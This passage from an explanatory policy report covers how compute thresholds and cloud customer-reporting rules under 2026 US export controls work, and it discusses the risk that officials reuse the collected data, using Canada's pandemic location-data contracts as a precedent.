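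Identity checks suit export controls, which depend on where a company is based. They can't enforce a threshold on training runs, because an American developer could pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in an American data centre without triggering either of the 2026 rules. Three proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would address domestic developers more directly. Their main measures, such as government evaluations and powers to block dangerous models, target the companies that build models rather than the clouds that host them. None of the three was law as of early December 2026.

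### When officials find new uses for the data

Once companies have a working system for reporting on their customers, officials may want to use it for other purposes. Canada's health agency first used phone location data for COVID-19. In December 2021, according to a report by the House of Commons of Canada, the government invited bids to supply such data for the pandemic "and for other public health applications". The contract would have run until May 2023, with options for three more years. The expansion was fairly modest, since the data would still have served public health, but it was open-ended enough to alarm people.

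American export controls have changed more. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the government decided in 2009 that providing computing power through a cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. But the licensing system, designed mainly for goods and software, now also controls who may rent computers in other countries. The change was made publicly, and companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

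The newer rules also combine security and economic purposes from the beginning. To sell H200s to China, an exporter must supply evidence on military uses and remote users, and on whether American customers would wait longer for chips. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. A data centre that investigates its customers' owners for security reasons could therefore end up supplying evidence for a trade dispute.

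How serious this worry is depends on what a reporting system collects. A statement that a company's training run passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the third quarter has few other uses. A list of every Chinese firm renting chips from a certain cloud would interest intelligence agencies, trade negotiators and rival cloud companies, and detailed telemetry would interest a developer's competitors. The US rules of 2026 avoid collecting telemetry, but they do collect customer lists, which are easy to reuse for other purposes.

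A law could forbid any use of the data except checking the threshold, much as the EU's statistics regulation keeps identifiable data from being used for enforcement. Under a complete ban, a regulator that found signs of a serious crime could not tell the police. Requiring a court order for each exception would allow such reports while making routine reuse difficult.

An expiry date also helps, because officials who want to keep receiving the data have to ask again. The Canadian agency's contract with TELUS ended in October 2021. To get more data, the agency had to publish a request for bids, and press coverage of that request led to the 12 complaints.
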